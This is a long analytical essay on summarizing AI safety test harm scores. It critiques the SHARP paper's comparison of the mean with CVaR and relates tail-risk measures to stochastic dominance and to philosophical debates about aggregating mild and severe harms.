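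In Abhishek and colleagues' table, two other models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, rank seventh and eighth respectively on both measures, although the paper presents them as a "decision flip" that shows why the tail matters. DeepSeek-Chat's mean is 7% higher and its CVaR is 8% higher. The interval for the difference in CVaR runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the test can't establish which model has the worse tail.

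None of the 55 pairs supports the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. In 18 pairs, one model's CVaR is more than twice the other's, but the means in these pairs are not similar. The closest are those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which differ by a factor of 2.8. Only six pairs have means within 10% of each other, and their CVaRs differ by at most 13%.

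The paper also describes the range of the means as comparatively narrow. This is true in absolute terms, but the means vary much more in proportion. The highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest. A reader who saw only the CVaRs would therefore think the models differ less than a reader who saw the means.

The choice of summary would also make little difference to a developer who used the scores to screen models. Abhishek and colleagues recommend setting a limit on CVaR and excluding every model above it. A CVaR limit of 4 would admit the first five models in the table, as would a limit of 0.6 on the mean. A limit on the mean could reproduce the result of any CVaR limit except one between 3.50 and 3.78, which would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

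### Is the one reversal real?

Abhishek and colleagues compared the models' CVaRs by resampling the prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model, and calculating an interval for the difference between each pair of models. They count a pair as separable if its interval excludes zero, which was true of 44 of the 55 pairs. They publish intervals for six of the other 11 pairs, but the pair of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro is not one of those six.

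That pair is almost certainly one of the remaining five. Its two CVaRs differ by only 0.28, while the intervals in the table above imply a margin of error of 0.58 for the difference, if the errors in the two CVaRs are independent. The same rough calculation for all 55 pairs finds exactly 11 that are inseparable, including the six that the paper lists. So the mean and the CVaR give the same order in every pair whose CVaRs the test can distinguish.

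The mean separates slightly more pairs than CVaR does, about 49 when the same calculation uses the intervals for the means. CVaR separates fewer mainly because the models' CVaRs are proportionally closer together. CVaR isn't always less precise than the mean. The interval is about ±7% of the mean and ±20% of the CVaR for Llama 3.1 405B, ±17% and ±20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ±9% and ±6% for gpt-oss-120b.

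Even 44 may be slightly too many, because each of the 55 comparisons has its own 5% chance of a false difference and the count doesn't correct for this. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared exam questions and concluded that claims about which of two models ranks higher need both question-by-question pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The SHARP count uses pairing but not the correction. A separate SHARP analysis compares the models' scores prompt by prompt, applies the correction, and distinguishes 48 pairs.

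These results concern the worst 5% of responses. A failure that happens once in 1,000 prompts would contribute about one of the 46 responses in SHARP's tail, and the study drew only one response per prompt. The agreement between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence about much rarer failures.

### Judges and definitions change more

How much does replacing the mean with CVaR matter compared with other choices a tester makes? The paper reports the agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, which converts easily into a number of reversed pairs:

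τ = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs) / 55

A τ of 0.964 means that one pair has changed order. The table compares several rankings with SHARP's main one, by CVaR at 0.95:

| Change to the main ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| Use the mean log-risk | 1 |
| Set the tail level at 0.90 | 1 |
| Set the tail level at 0.975 | 1 |
| Use the mean of *h*, without the logarithm | 2 |
| Leave out Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge | 3 |
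| Leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 3 |
| Leave out GPT-5.1 as a judge | 0 |
| Use CVaR of the highest of the four harm scores | 4 |

Moving the tail level from 0.95 to 0.90 changes the ranking by the same amount as replacing CVaR with the mean. Removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge changes it three times as much. Both judges are also among the models tested, and Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may bias the scores. A tester with a limited budget would learn more about SHARP's ranking from human labels than from another summary of the same scores.

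### Why the rankings agree

The logarithm may be part of the reason. A response with an *h* of 1 adds 13.8 to a model's total, about 20 times as much as a response with an *h* of 0.5 and three times as much as one with an *h* of 0.99. The mean log-risk therefore already weights severe responses heavily, so it should rank models much as a tail summary does. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and the paper doesn't test it directly.

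The paper's other tables suggest that the logarithm explains only a little of the agreement between the mean and CVaR. When both are calculated from *h* itself, they disagree on three pairs instead of one, and the CVaRs in those pairs differ by no more than 0.004. For each of the four harm scores, which also involve no logarithm, the mean and CVaR disagree on two or three pairs out of 55.

A simpler explanation is that the models differ mostly in how harmful they are overall. Models that score higher on typical prompts also score higher on their worst prompts. The two summaries also share data, because the mean includes the 46 prompts in the tail, which contribute about 55% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean and about 20% of Llama 3.1 405B's.

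Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher CVaR than Gemini 1.5 Pro for all four types of harm, but its mean is lower for three and the same for the fourth. This looks like a real difference in how the models' harm is distributed across prompts, though the four results aren't independent because they come from the same responses and judges.

The logarithm also makes CVaR sensitive to tiny differences near the top of the scale. If one of the 46 responses moved from an *h* of 0.99 to 1, CVaR would rise by 9.2 / 46 = 0.20. Two such changes would reverse the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

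Bias scores can easily reach exactly 1 because SHARP multiplies the basic score by up to 1.5 if the bias is explicit and involves overlapping identities, then caps the result at 1. A basic score of 0.67 can therefore become 1. Bias accounts for a larger share of CVaR for Llama 3.3 70B (44%) and Llama 3.1 405B (39%) than for any other model, which may be why these two have such wide intervals.

### When the rankings must agree

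Economists compare whole distributions with a method called stochastic dominance, which shows when the choice of summary cannot matter. It has two main versions.

Under *first-order dominance*, one model is safer than another if, for every threshold, its share of responses above the threshold is no higher. Its mean, its maximum, all its quantiles and its CVaR at every tail level are then also no higher than the other model's. Changing the scale doesn't change which model is safer, as long as worse responses still get higher scores.

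That last property matters for SHARP because Abhishek and colleagues describe *h* and the log-risk as meaningful only for putting responses in order. This gives no reason to prefer either scale for measuring the distances between responses, yet the mean and CVaR both depend on those distances. DeepSeek-Chat has a lower mean log-risk than Mistral Large (1.30 against 1.32), but a higher mean *h* (0.434 against 0.413). First-order dominance would rule out this reversal, so neither model dominates the other.

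*Second-order dominance* is a weaker condition. It requires only that one model's CVaR be no higher than the other's at every tail level from 0 upward. Since CVaR at level 0 is the mean, the safer model can't have the higher mean. It is also no worse on any spectral measure, on entropic risk, or on any severity-weighted mean in which each further step of severity adds at least as much weight as the step before. It can still have the higher quantile at some levels.

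The three invented models show second-order dominance without first-order dominance. At every tail level, model A's CVaR is no higher than model C's, and model C's is no higher than model B's. Every summary covered by second-order dominance therefore ranks them A, C, B from safest to least safe, possibly with ties. But model B has the fewest responses above 0 and the most above 0.2, so there is no first-order dominance between it and either of the other models. Model B also has the lowest VaR at 0.95.

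The mean and CVaR can rank two models in opposite orders only if the models' CVaRs cross between level 0 and the chosen level. The CVaRs of models A and B would cross at level 0.90 if model A had 300 mild failures instead of 100.

If one model's mean is enough times larger than another's, the two summaries can't rank the models differently. CVaR is never lower than the mean, and when no score is negative, it is at most the mean divided by 1 − α. At the 0.95 level, a model whose mean is more than 20 times another's must therefore have the higher CVaR. At 0.99, its mean would have to be more than 100 times the other's. No pair of models in SHARP has means that differ by a factor of 20, so these bounds don't guarantee that the rankings agree.

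A tester can check first-order dominance from a table of how many responses fall into each severity category. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes this kind of breakdown. It evaluates a training method that teaches a model to give the safest helpful answer it can instead of refusing, and reports that the method shifts responses from more severe categories to less severe ones. If the total share of unsafe responses doesn't rise, and the share at or above each severity level falls, the new model is safer by any of these summaries.

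### Ranking models by dominance

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to rank language models this way. They compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic measures of answer quality into one score. Higher scores are better here, so the tail consists of the lowest scores. Flan-T5, an early Google model, ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard summary, but last by second-order dominance. They take this as a warning that leaderboards can overlook a model's failures.

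The warning is reasonable, but mean win rate isn't the same as mean score. In one version, it is the share of prompts on which a model beats all the others, so a model with many narrow wins and some terrible answers can do well on it. Nitsure and colleagues also define a version that compares average scores, but they explain the result by saying that the win rate only counts wins, which fits the first version better. Flan-T5's fall is therefore poor evidence that the mean and the tail disagree.

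The dominance ranking is also less sensitive to the tail than it sounds. Exact dominance is hard to establish from a limited sample, so Nitsure and colleagues use a relaxed version. Adapted to harm scores, it works as follows:

1. For each model, add up the scores in the worst 1% of responses, the worst 2% and so on up to 100%, and draw the totals as a curve.
2. For each pair of models, square the gap between the two curves at every point.
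3. Calculate what share of the total squared gap counts against each model.
4. Average these shares over all of a model's rivals, and rank the models by the result.

With 300 mild failures, model A has lower totals than model B for the worst 1% to 9% of responses, but more than 99% of the squared gap favours model B. The totals for small shares of the responses are small, and squaring the gaps makes them count for even less. The method would therefore rank model B as safer, as the mean does, even though model B's CVaR at 0.95 is twice as high as model A's.

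The same paper ranks five open models by the toxicity of their text, using about 20,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and ten continuations of each. On the full set, the first-order and second-order rankings are identical. On the toxic prompts alone, two Llama 2 models switch places under one way of combining the toxicity measures, and the rest of the order stays the same.

As with SHARP, how the team produced the scores affected the ranking more than the choice of summary did. When the classifier read only the continuations of toxic openings, MPT 30B ranked first and Llama 2 70B fourth. When it read each opening together with its continuation, the two models swapped places.

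Nitsure and colleagues also warn against the common practice of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score to penalize risk. For identity attacks in continuations of non-toxic openings, this ranks Llama 2 7B first and MPT 30B second, while second-order dominance reverses their order. Unusually good responses increase the standard deviation just as unusually bad ones do, so subtracting it can lower the rank of a model whose scores vary mostly on the safe side.

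### Other comparisons

If two models have the same mean and the same CVaR, tail shape could in principle tell them apart, because one tail might thin out quickly while the other contains a few extreme responses. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) tried to test this with four open models, also on RealToxicityPrompts. It set five checks in advance that the data had to pass before any claim about tail shape. With both kinds of toxicity scorer, the data failed before the models could be compared. According to the study, researchers using an ordinary analysis without those checks could have published any of three false findings.

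This failure means that a tester can't yet rely on tail shape to break a tie, at least with these toxicity classifiers. The models' tails may still differ in shape.

Failure rates and quantiles can also move in opposite directions. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, safety training lowered one model's failure rate but raised its highest quantiles.

A medical leaderboard shows a larger change. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) starts from a ranking based on which of two answers clinicians preferred, then penalizes answers that violate clinical safety. Several cautious models move up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones move down. According to the study, part of the movement may reflect the mix of tasks, because different specialties tested different models on different cases. The change also comes from adding safety ratings, which no tail summary of the preference scores could have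 supplied.

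## What each summary assumes about severe harm

Two testers can agree on every score a model receives and still disagree about whether it is safe enough. One may think that a hundred mild harms are as bad as twenty severe ones, while the other thinks that no number of mild harms could be that bad. Anyone who picks a summary takes a side in this disagreement, even without realizing it, and more prompts and better judges won't resolve it.

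### How many mild failures outweigh a severe one?

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts. The first model's failures are all complete and score 1 each, while the second's are all mild and score 0.2 each. The table gives the smallest number of mild failures that makes the second model look worse than the first.

| | Against 5 complete failures | Against 20 complete failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26 | 101 |
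| Failure rate, counting scores of 0.2 or more | 6 | 21 |
| Maximum | no number | no number |
| VaR at 0.95 | 51 | 51 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 11 | no number |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 26 | no number |
| CVaR at 0.99 | no number | no number |

Using the mean as a moral rule implies that only total harm matters, so enough mild harms always outweigh a severe one. The scores determine how many mild harms equal a severe one. Here, five mild failures equal one complete failure, which is why models A, B and C tie.

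Under the maximum, no number of mild failures can outweigh a single complete one. Models B and C tie because the maximum depends only on the severity of the worst harm, not on how many people suffer it.

A tester can put severe harms first without discarding that number, for example by counting complete failures and using mild ones only to break ties. The order is then A (0 complete failures), C (5) and B (20). A severity-weighted mean can do the same on a finite test. Mild failures on 1,000 prompts add up to at most 200, so a complete failure that scores over 200 outweighs all of them.

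A quantile sets aside a fixed share of the worst responses, however harmful they are. At 0.95, model B's 20 complete failures are all among the 50 responses set aside, so B looks safest. This is reasonable for factory parts that are all equally useless once they fall outside a tolerance, but it is hard to defend when the responses set aside might be instructions for making weapons.

CVaR gives every unit of harm in the tail the same weight and gives no weight to the rest. At a tail level of 0.95, the tail holds 50 responses, and 50 mild failures add up to the same harm as 10 complete failures. Mild failures can therefore match at most 10 complete failures, however many mild failures there are. The limit is 20 complete failures at a tail level of 0.90 and 2 at 0.99. Few people's views about mild and severe harm would change at exactly these points.

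The choice of α also determines which failures count, based on their rank rather than their severity. A mild failure gets full weight if the model has few worse ones, but may get none if it has many.

### Possible futures and actual responses

An investor's worst 5% is a set of possible futures, at most one of which will happen, so giving them extra weight expresses a dislike of uncertainty. The tail of a safety test is different when many people use the model. If a million requests resemble the test prompts and the test rates are right, model B will fail completely 20,000 times, give or take 300, and model A will fail mildly about 100,000 times. The total harm is almost certain to be close to 20,000 units with either model, so a developer who prefers model A is giving priority to avoiding severe harms, and uncertainty has little to do with the choice.

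The same formulas can describe gambles and social distributions. Buchak (2017) points out in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that a gamble assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, while a social distribution assigns one to each person. Both require combining the values at many "positions" into one overall value.

However, a good reason for caution about one's own future may not be a good reason for favouring one person over another. Rawls (1974) insists in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". Buchak also discusses evidence that people accept trade-offs between their own best and worst cases that they reject between the best-off and worst-off person. A tail level that suits an investor is therefore not automatically appropriate for harms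 to different people.

The most harmful response also doesn't necessarily affect the person who ends up worst off. Someone who gets twenty slightly wrong answers about their medication may end up worse off than someone who gets one response that scores 1. Most victims of a weapon recipe will never have used the model. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that the strength of a patient's claim to medical care depends both on how much they stand to gain and on how badly off they would otherwise be, so the worst-off person may not have the strongest claim. A tester who wants to give priority to the worst-off has to know who suffers each harm and add up the harms for each person, which a list of scores per response doesn't allow.

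Uncertainty about the failure rate is like an investor's uncertainty, because heavy use doesn't average it out. Suppose one model is known to fail completely on 1 in 1,000 requests. Another has a 90% chance of never failing completely and a 10% chance of doing so on 1 in 100. For any single request, both have a 1 in 1,000 chance of complete failure, so CVaR over single responses is the same for both. Over a million requests, the first model fails about 1,000 times, while the second fails either never or about 10,000 times. CVaR at 0.95 over these possible totals is about 1,000 for the first and 10,000 for the second. A developer who dislikes this uncertainty needs to look at the possible totals or at an upper confidence limit for the failure rate.

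### Harsanyi and Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about how much the worst position should count. Both imagined people choosing their society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it.

Buchak describes the assumptions that lead Harsanyi to favour the average. Everyone has an equal chance of being each person, everyone agrees on how good each person's life would be, and rational people maximise expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. They would therefore choose the society with the highest average well-being. By the same reasoning, someone equally likely to suffer the harm from any of the 1,000 responses would have no preference among models A, B and C, if the scores accurately measure how bad the harms are.

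The best reply to the objection that the mean neglects severe harm is that the scores should already reflect severity. If one complete failure is worse than five mild ones and the scores don't reflect that, the tester should correct them with severity weights and still take the mean.

Harsanyi argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. It judges each option only by its worst case, however unlikely, as in Buchak's example of someone who never drives because an accident is possible. In a safety test, comparing models by their maximum harm score would favour one that scores 0.99 on all 1,000 prompts over one that scores 1 on a single prompt and 0 on the other 999.

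In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls rejects the idea that larger gains for the many can make up for sacrifices imposed on a few. According to Buchak, one of his two arguments for maximin is that people behind the veil of ignorance can't assign probabilities to the places they might occupy, so they should be cautious. This argument is weak for a tester with 1,000 scored responses, who can estimate how often each kind of failure happens, but it has some force for attacks that the test left out.

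Rawls's other argument, which doesn't depend on uncertainty, is that we ask a lot of the people with the least when we ask them to accept still less so that others can have more. The better-off also give something up under maximin, but they find this easier to accept because they remain better off. Buchak replies that the better-off are owed a justification too. They might accept losing 20 units of well-being so that the worst-off gain 10, but they would hardly accept losing 2,000 for the same gain.

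Neither argument gives much support to the maximum as a summary of test scores. Rawls applies maximin only after everyone has adequate basic liberties, and he uses it to compare the lifetime prospects of social groups, which are different in kind from a single bad response. His objection to sacrificing a few for the many is more relevant, because a mean can hide harm to a few people behind good results for many others.

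*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. It finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but concludes that simple addition is only one of many rules that might be correct.

### Buchak's middle position

Buchak defends a rule between the average and maximin. In her example, someone with a dull but secure job worth 4 units of utility could join a risky start-up instead. The start-up has a 20% chance of ending in a life worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so a person who maximises expected utility would narrowly prefer the start-up. Someone following maximin would compare only the worst outcomes, 1 and 4, and keep the secure job.

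Buchak's rule starts with the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The start-up guarantees 1 unit. It offers 3 more with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3 and a final 1 with probability 0.01. If r(p) is p², its value is

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

This is well below 4, so a person with this attitude to risk keeps the secure job. If r(p) equals p, the result is the ordinary expected utility.

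When applied to harm scores, the same function r(p) = p² gives risk-weighted harms of 0.0380 for model A, 0.0387 for model C and 0.0396 for model B. Each figure is also the average score of the worse of two randomly drawn responses. The models hardly differ because p² gives almost the same weight to all responses in the worst few per cent. Using r(p) = p⁵⁰ instead gives the average score of the worst of 50 randomly drawn responses, which differs clearly between the models.

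CVaR also fits this framework. Its r(p) is 0 until p reaches α and then rises in a straight line to 1. This meets Buchak's requirement that r never fall as p rises, but not her tentative suggestion that r should always rise. Her view of fairness, "relative prioritarianism", gives some weight to everyone and extra weight to people who are worse off than others. An average of the mean and CVaR fits this view better than CVaR alone.

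The view also differs from prioritarianism, which gives priority to people who are badly off in absolute terms. Its counterpart in a safety test is a severity-weighted mean, because a score of 1 gets the same weight whatever the other responses score, whereas in a tail summary a response's weight depends on its rank.

Buchak thinks that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. People can reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give the acquaintance ice unless you know that they would take the risk.

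A developer who releases a model also chooses for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. Someone who sends one request faces a 10% chance of a mild harm with model A and a 2% chance of a harm five times as large with model B. The expected harm is the same, so Buchak's rule favours model A. The rule doesn't justify judging a model by its worst response alone, because Buchak holds that people who could have been better off always deserve some explanation, even though bad outcomes need a stronger justification than good ones.

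*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), a reply to Buchak, argues that when it is unclear which distribution a policy will produce, her approach can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people, and choices that are certain to lead to a worse distribution. This objection matters for AI testing because a developer rarely knows how harm will be distributed after release.

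### Limits on adding up small harms

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's well-known example against adding up small harms. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station with a mashed hand and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match will last another hour. Scanlon expects readers to agree that we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram jokes that some Harvard philosophers might rescue him but doubts that most people share the conviction.

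*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) turns this kind of judgement into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is close enough in size. Among the harms that count, the principle favours preventing those with the larger weighted total. On this view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

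The later paper proposes a test for "close enough". Suppose you could use your own resources either to save yourself from paraplegia or to save a stranger's life. Voorhoeve thinks you are permitted to save yourself, so paraplegia is relevant to a death. But you are not permitted to let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache is not relevant to a death.

Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and members of a European philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, and 4% said both could. Very few respondents therefore accepted the unlimited adding-up that a mean requires, though Voorhoeve acknowledges that they don't represent the general public.

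The maximum is far stricter than this. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) considers the principle that anything worse than a mild headache is worse than any number of mild headaches, and calls it "wildly implausible". Under that principle, one mildly sprained ankle would be worse than billions of mild headaches. The maximum applies the same principle at every point on the scale, so one score of 0.76 outweighs any number of scores of 0.75.

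Norcross then argues that enough lesser harms can outweigh even a death. Enough severe mutilations would be worse than one death, enough of some lesser injury would be worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to headaches. If each step is right and "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either find a step where no number of the lesser harms is enough or give up transitivity. Norcross finds both options less plausible than the conclusion.

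Norcross adds that most people already accept something similar. They don't think governments have to impose a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit, although it would save lives and the main drawback would be inconvenience. One reply is that drivers accept the risk, but Norcross points out that the victims include children and people who die from air pollution. Another reply is that governments that allow higher speeds only let people die, whereas his original example involves killing someone to cure headaches. He answers that the distinction helps only if killing one person is worse than letting any number die.

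*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a two-step argument. First, one death is better than giving five million people a one-in-a-million risk of death, since that risk would be expected to kill five. Second, giving them that risk is better than giving each of them a day-long headache. If both judgements are right, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

The best reply is to deny the first step. Each of the five million could reasonably accept a tiny risk in exchange for a day without a headache, while a person singled out to die could not accept that exchange. But on this reply, whether an action is acceptable depends on how the risk is spread, even if more people are expected to die.

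A different problem arises when people make the same choice many times. Sparing a million people a migraine seems more important than sparing one person a one-in-a-million risk of death. But someone who makes that choice a million times should expect about one death. If no number of migraines can outweigh a death, was each choice wrong? Releasing a widely used model involves a similar tradeoff, because millions of people get small benefits and each response carries a tiny risk of severe harm. A developer who never let small benefits outweigh that risk could not release any model.

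Horton (2020) uses risk to argue, in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, that no view that partly limits adding up harms can be adequate. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the same problem arises without risk, and that such views really conflict with certain principles about making choices over time, which Wu rejects. Mann also defends such a view in *The relevance view*, answering the charge that Voorhoeve's principle is inconsistent.

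None of the usual test summaries matches Voorhoeve's principle. A tester could approximate it by finding the highest score among the models being compared, dropping every score below half that value and adding up the rest. For models A, B and C, this gives 0, 20 and 5. But a third model can then change how two others rank. Suppose model D scores 0.4 on 100 prompts and model E scores 0.6 on 10. When only these two are compared, their totals are 40 and 6, so E looks safer. If the comparison also includes a model that scores 1 on some prompt, the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5, D's total drops to 0, and D looks safer than E. Voorhoeve discusses the similar objection that his principle makes the priority between two treatments depend on which others are available.

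### The independence axiom

Severity weights and tail summaries can both express special concern about severe harm, but they differ on one of the axioms of expected utility theory. The independence axiom says that mixing the same third option into two others, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. For lists of outcomes X, Y and Z, and any share *p* above 0 and up to 1:

if X is better than Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z is better than *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z

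For a tester, the axiom means that adding prompts on which two models get identical scores must not change which model looks safer. A mean always satisfies it, whatever the severity weights, because the new prompts add the same amount to both models' totals.

CVaR can violate it. Take a version of model A with 300 mild failures instead of 100, and compare it with model B before and after adding 9,000 prompts that both models answer harmlessly:

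| | CVaR at 0.95, 1,000 prompts | CVaR at 0.95, 10,000 prompts | Mean, 1,000 prompts | Mean, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A with 300 mild failures | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The original tail includes only 50 of model A's 300 mild failures. The longer test has a tail of 500 responses, which includes all 300. Model A therefore goes from appearing half as harmful as model B to appearing three times as harmful, although the models behaved identically on every new prompt. Fixing the tail at the worst 50 responses would prevent this reversal, but not every reversal.

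Quantiles can also violate the axiom. At the 0.95 quantile, model B looks safer than the original model A (0 against 0.2). If the tester adds 40 prompts on which both fail completely, model B's quantile rises to 1 and model A's stays at 0.2. The order of the two models' maximums can't reverse, but a difference between them can become a tie when both models fail completely on a new prompt.

The argument for independence is that what two options share gives no reason to prefer either. Buchak rejects the corresponding requirement for social distributions. She argues that the weight of a person's interests depends on that person's rank, which depends on how others are doing. This position is coherent, and people who care about relative standing will find it natural. It is harder to apply to prompts, because testers often choose the number and mix of prompts for convenience.

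The practical drawback is that results for separate topics may not combine sensibly. Suppose model B also has one mild failure on the 9,000 new prompts and model A has none. The version of model A with 300 mild failures then has a lower CVaR than model B on the original list and on the new list, but a higher CVaR on the merged list. Views that limit adding up harms face a similar difficulty. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes Horton's objection that, under some of these views, two groups that each have the weaker case can have the stronger case once combined, and argues that this need not be fatal.

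### The harm outside the tail

A tail summary may not show how widespread moderate harm is. Model A's CVaR at 0.95 is 0.2 with its 100 mild failures, and it would also be 0.2 with 50, or if all 1,000 responses were mildly harmful. Over a million requests, the same CVaR could correspond to anywhere from 50,000 to a million mild harms. A developer who targeted only CVaR would see no improvement from fixing half of model A's failures.

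The model that always causes mild harm has a total harm of 200, while one that fails completely on 11 prompts and causes no harm on the rest has a total of 11. But CVaR at 0.95 is 0.20 for the first and 0.22 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. Many people would agree with that ranking if a score of 0.2 stands for a rude remark and 1 for a death, but far fewer would if 0.2 stands for advice that costs someone a month's wages. The survey answers about headaches and paraplegia changed with the size of the lesser harm, but a cutoff by rank stays the same whatever the lesser harm is.

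Averaging the mean and CVaR would reverse this comparison, giving 0.20 for the model that always causes mild harm and about 0.12 for the other. But the equal weighting is arbitrary, and a tester who uses it has to decide how much widespread mild harm matters, just as with severity weights.

### Rare disasters and regulators

Regulators in other fields face the same choice. The Basel Committee argued for moving banks from value at risk (VaR) to expected shortfall so that the size of extreme losses would count. That argument doesn't require weighting a large loss more than in proportion to its size, since expected shortfall averages the losses in the tail.

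Some industrial safety rules give large accidents extra weight. Societal-risk criteria limit how often a plant may have an accident that kills *N* or more people. If the limit is inversely proportional to *N*, accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A long-standing Dutch guideline for hazardous plants makes the limit inversely proportional to the square of *N*. It allows an accident with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

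The usual argument for a steeper limit is that one disaster with 100 deaths can overwhelm hospitals and devastate a community in ways that 100 separate accidents do not. The argument against it is that the money needed to prevent the rarest disasters could often save more lives if spent preventing ordinary accidents.

A tester could set limits of this kind on harm scores. Suppose at most 100 responses in 1,000 may score 0.2 or more. A score of 1 is five times as high, so a proportional limit would allow 20 complete failures, and models A, B and C would all pass. A squared limit would allow only 4 (100 / 25). Model A would still pass, model B would fail by a wide margin, and model C, with 5 complete failures, would fail by one.

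Industrial limits, however, count deaths in a single accident, whereas most harm scales stop at 1. Even under a squared limit, help with killing one person and help with killing thousands could therefore count the same. The reasons for extra caution about disasters apply to AI tests only if the scores distinguish a disaster from an ordinary severe harm.
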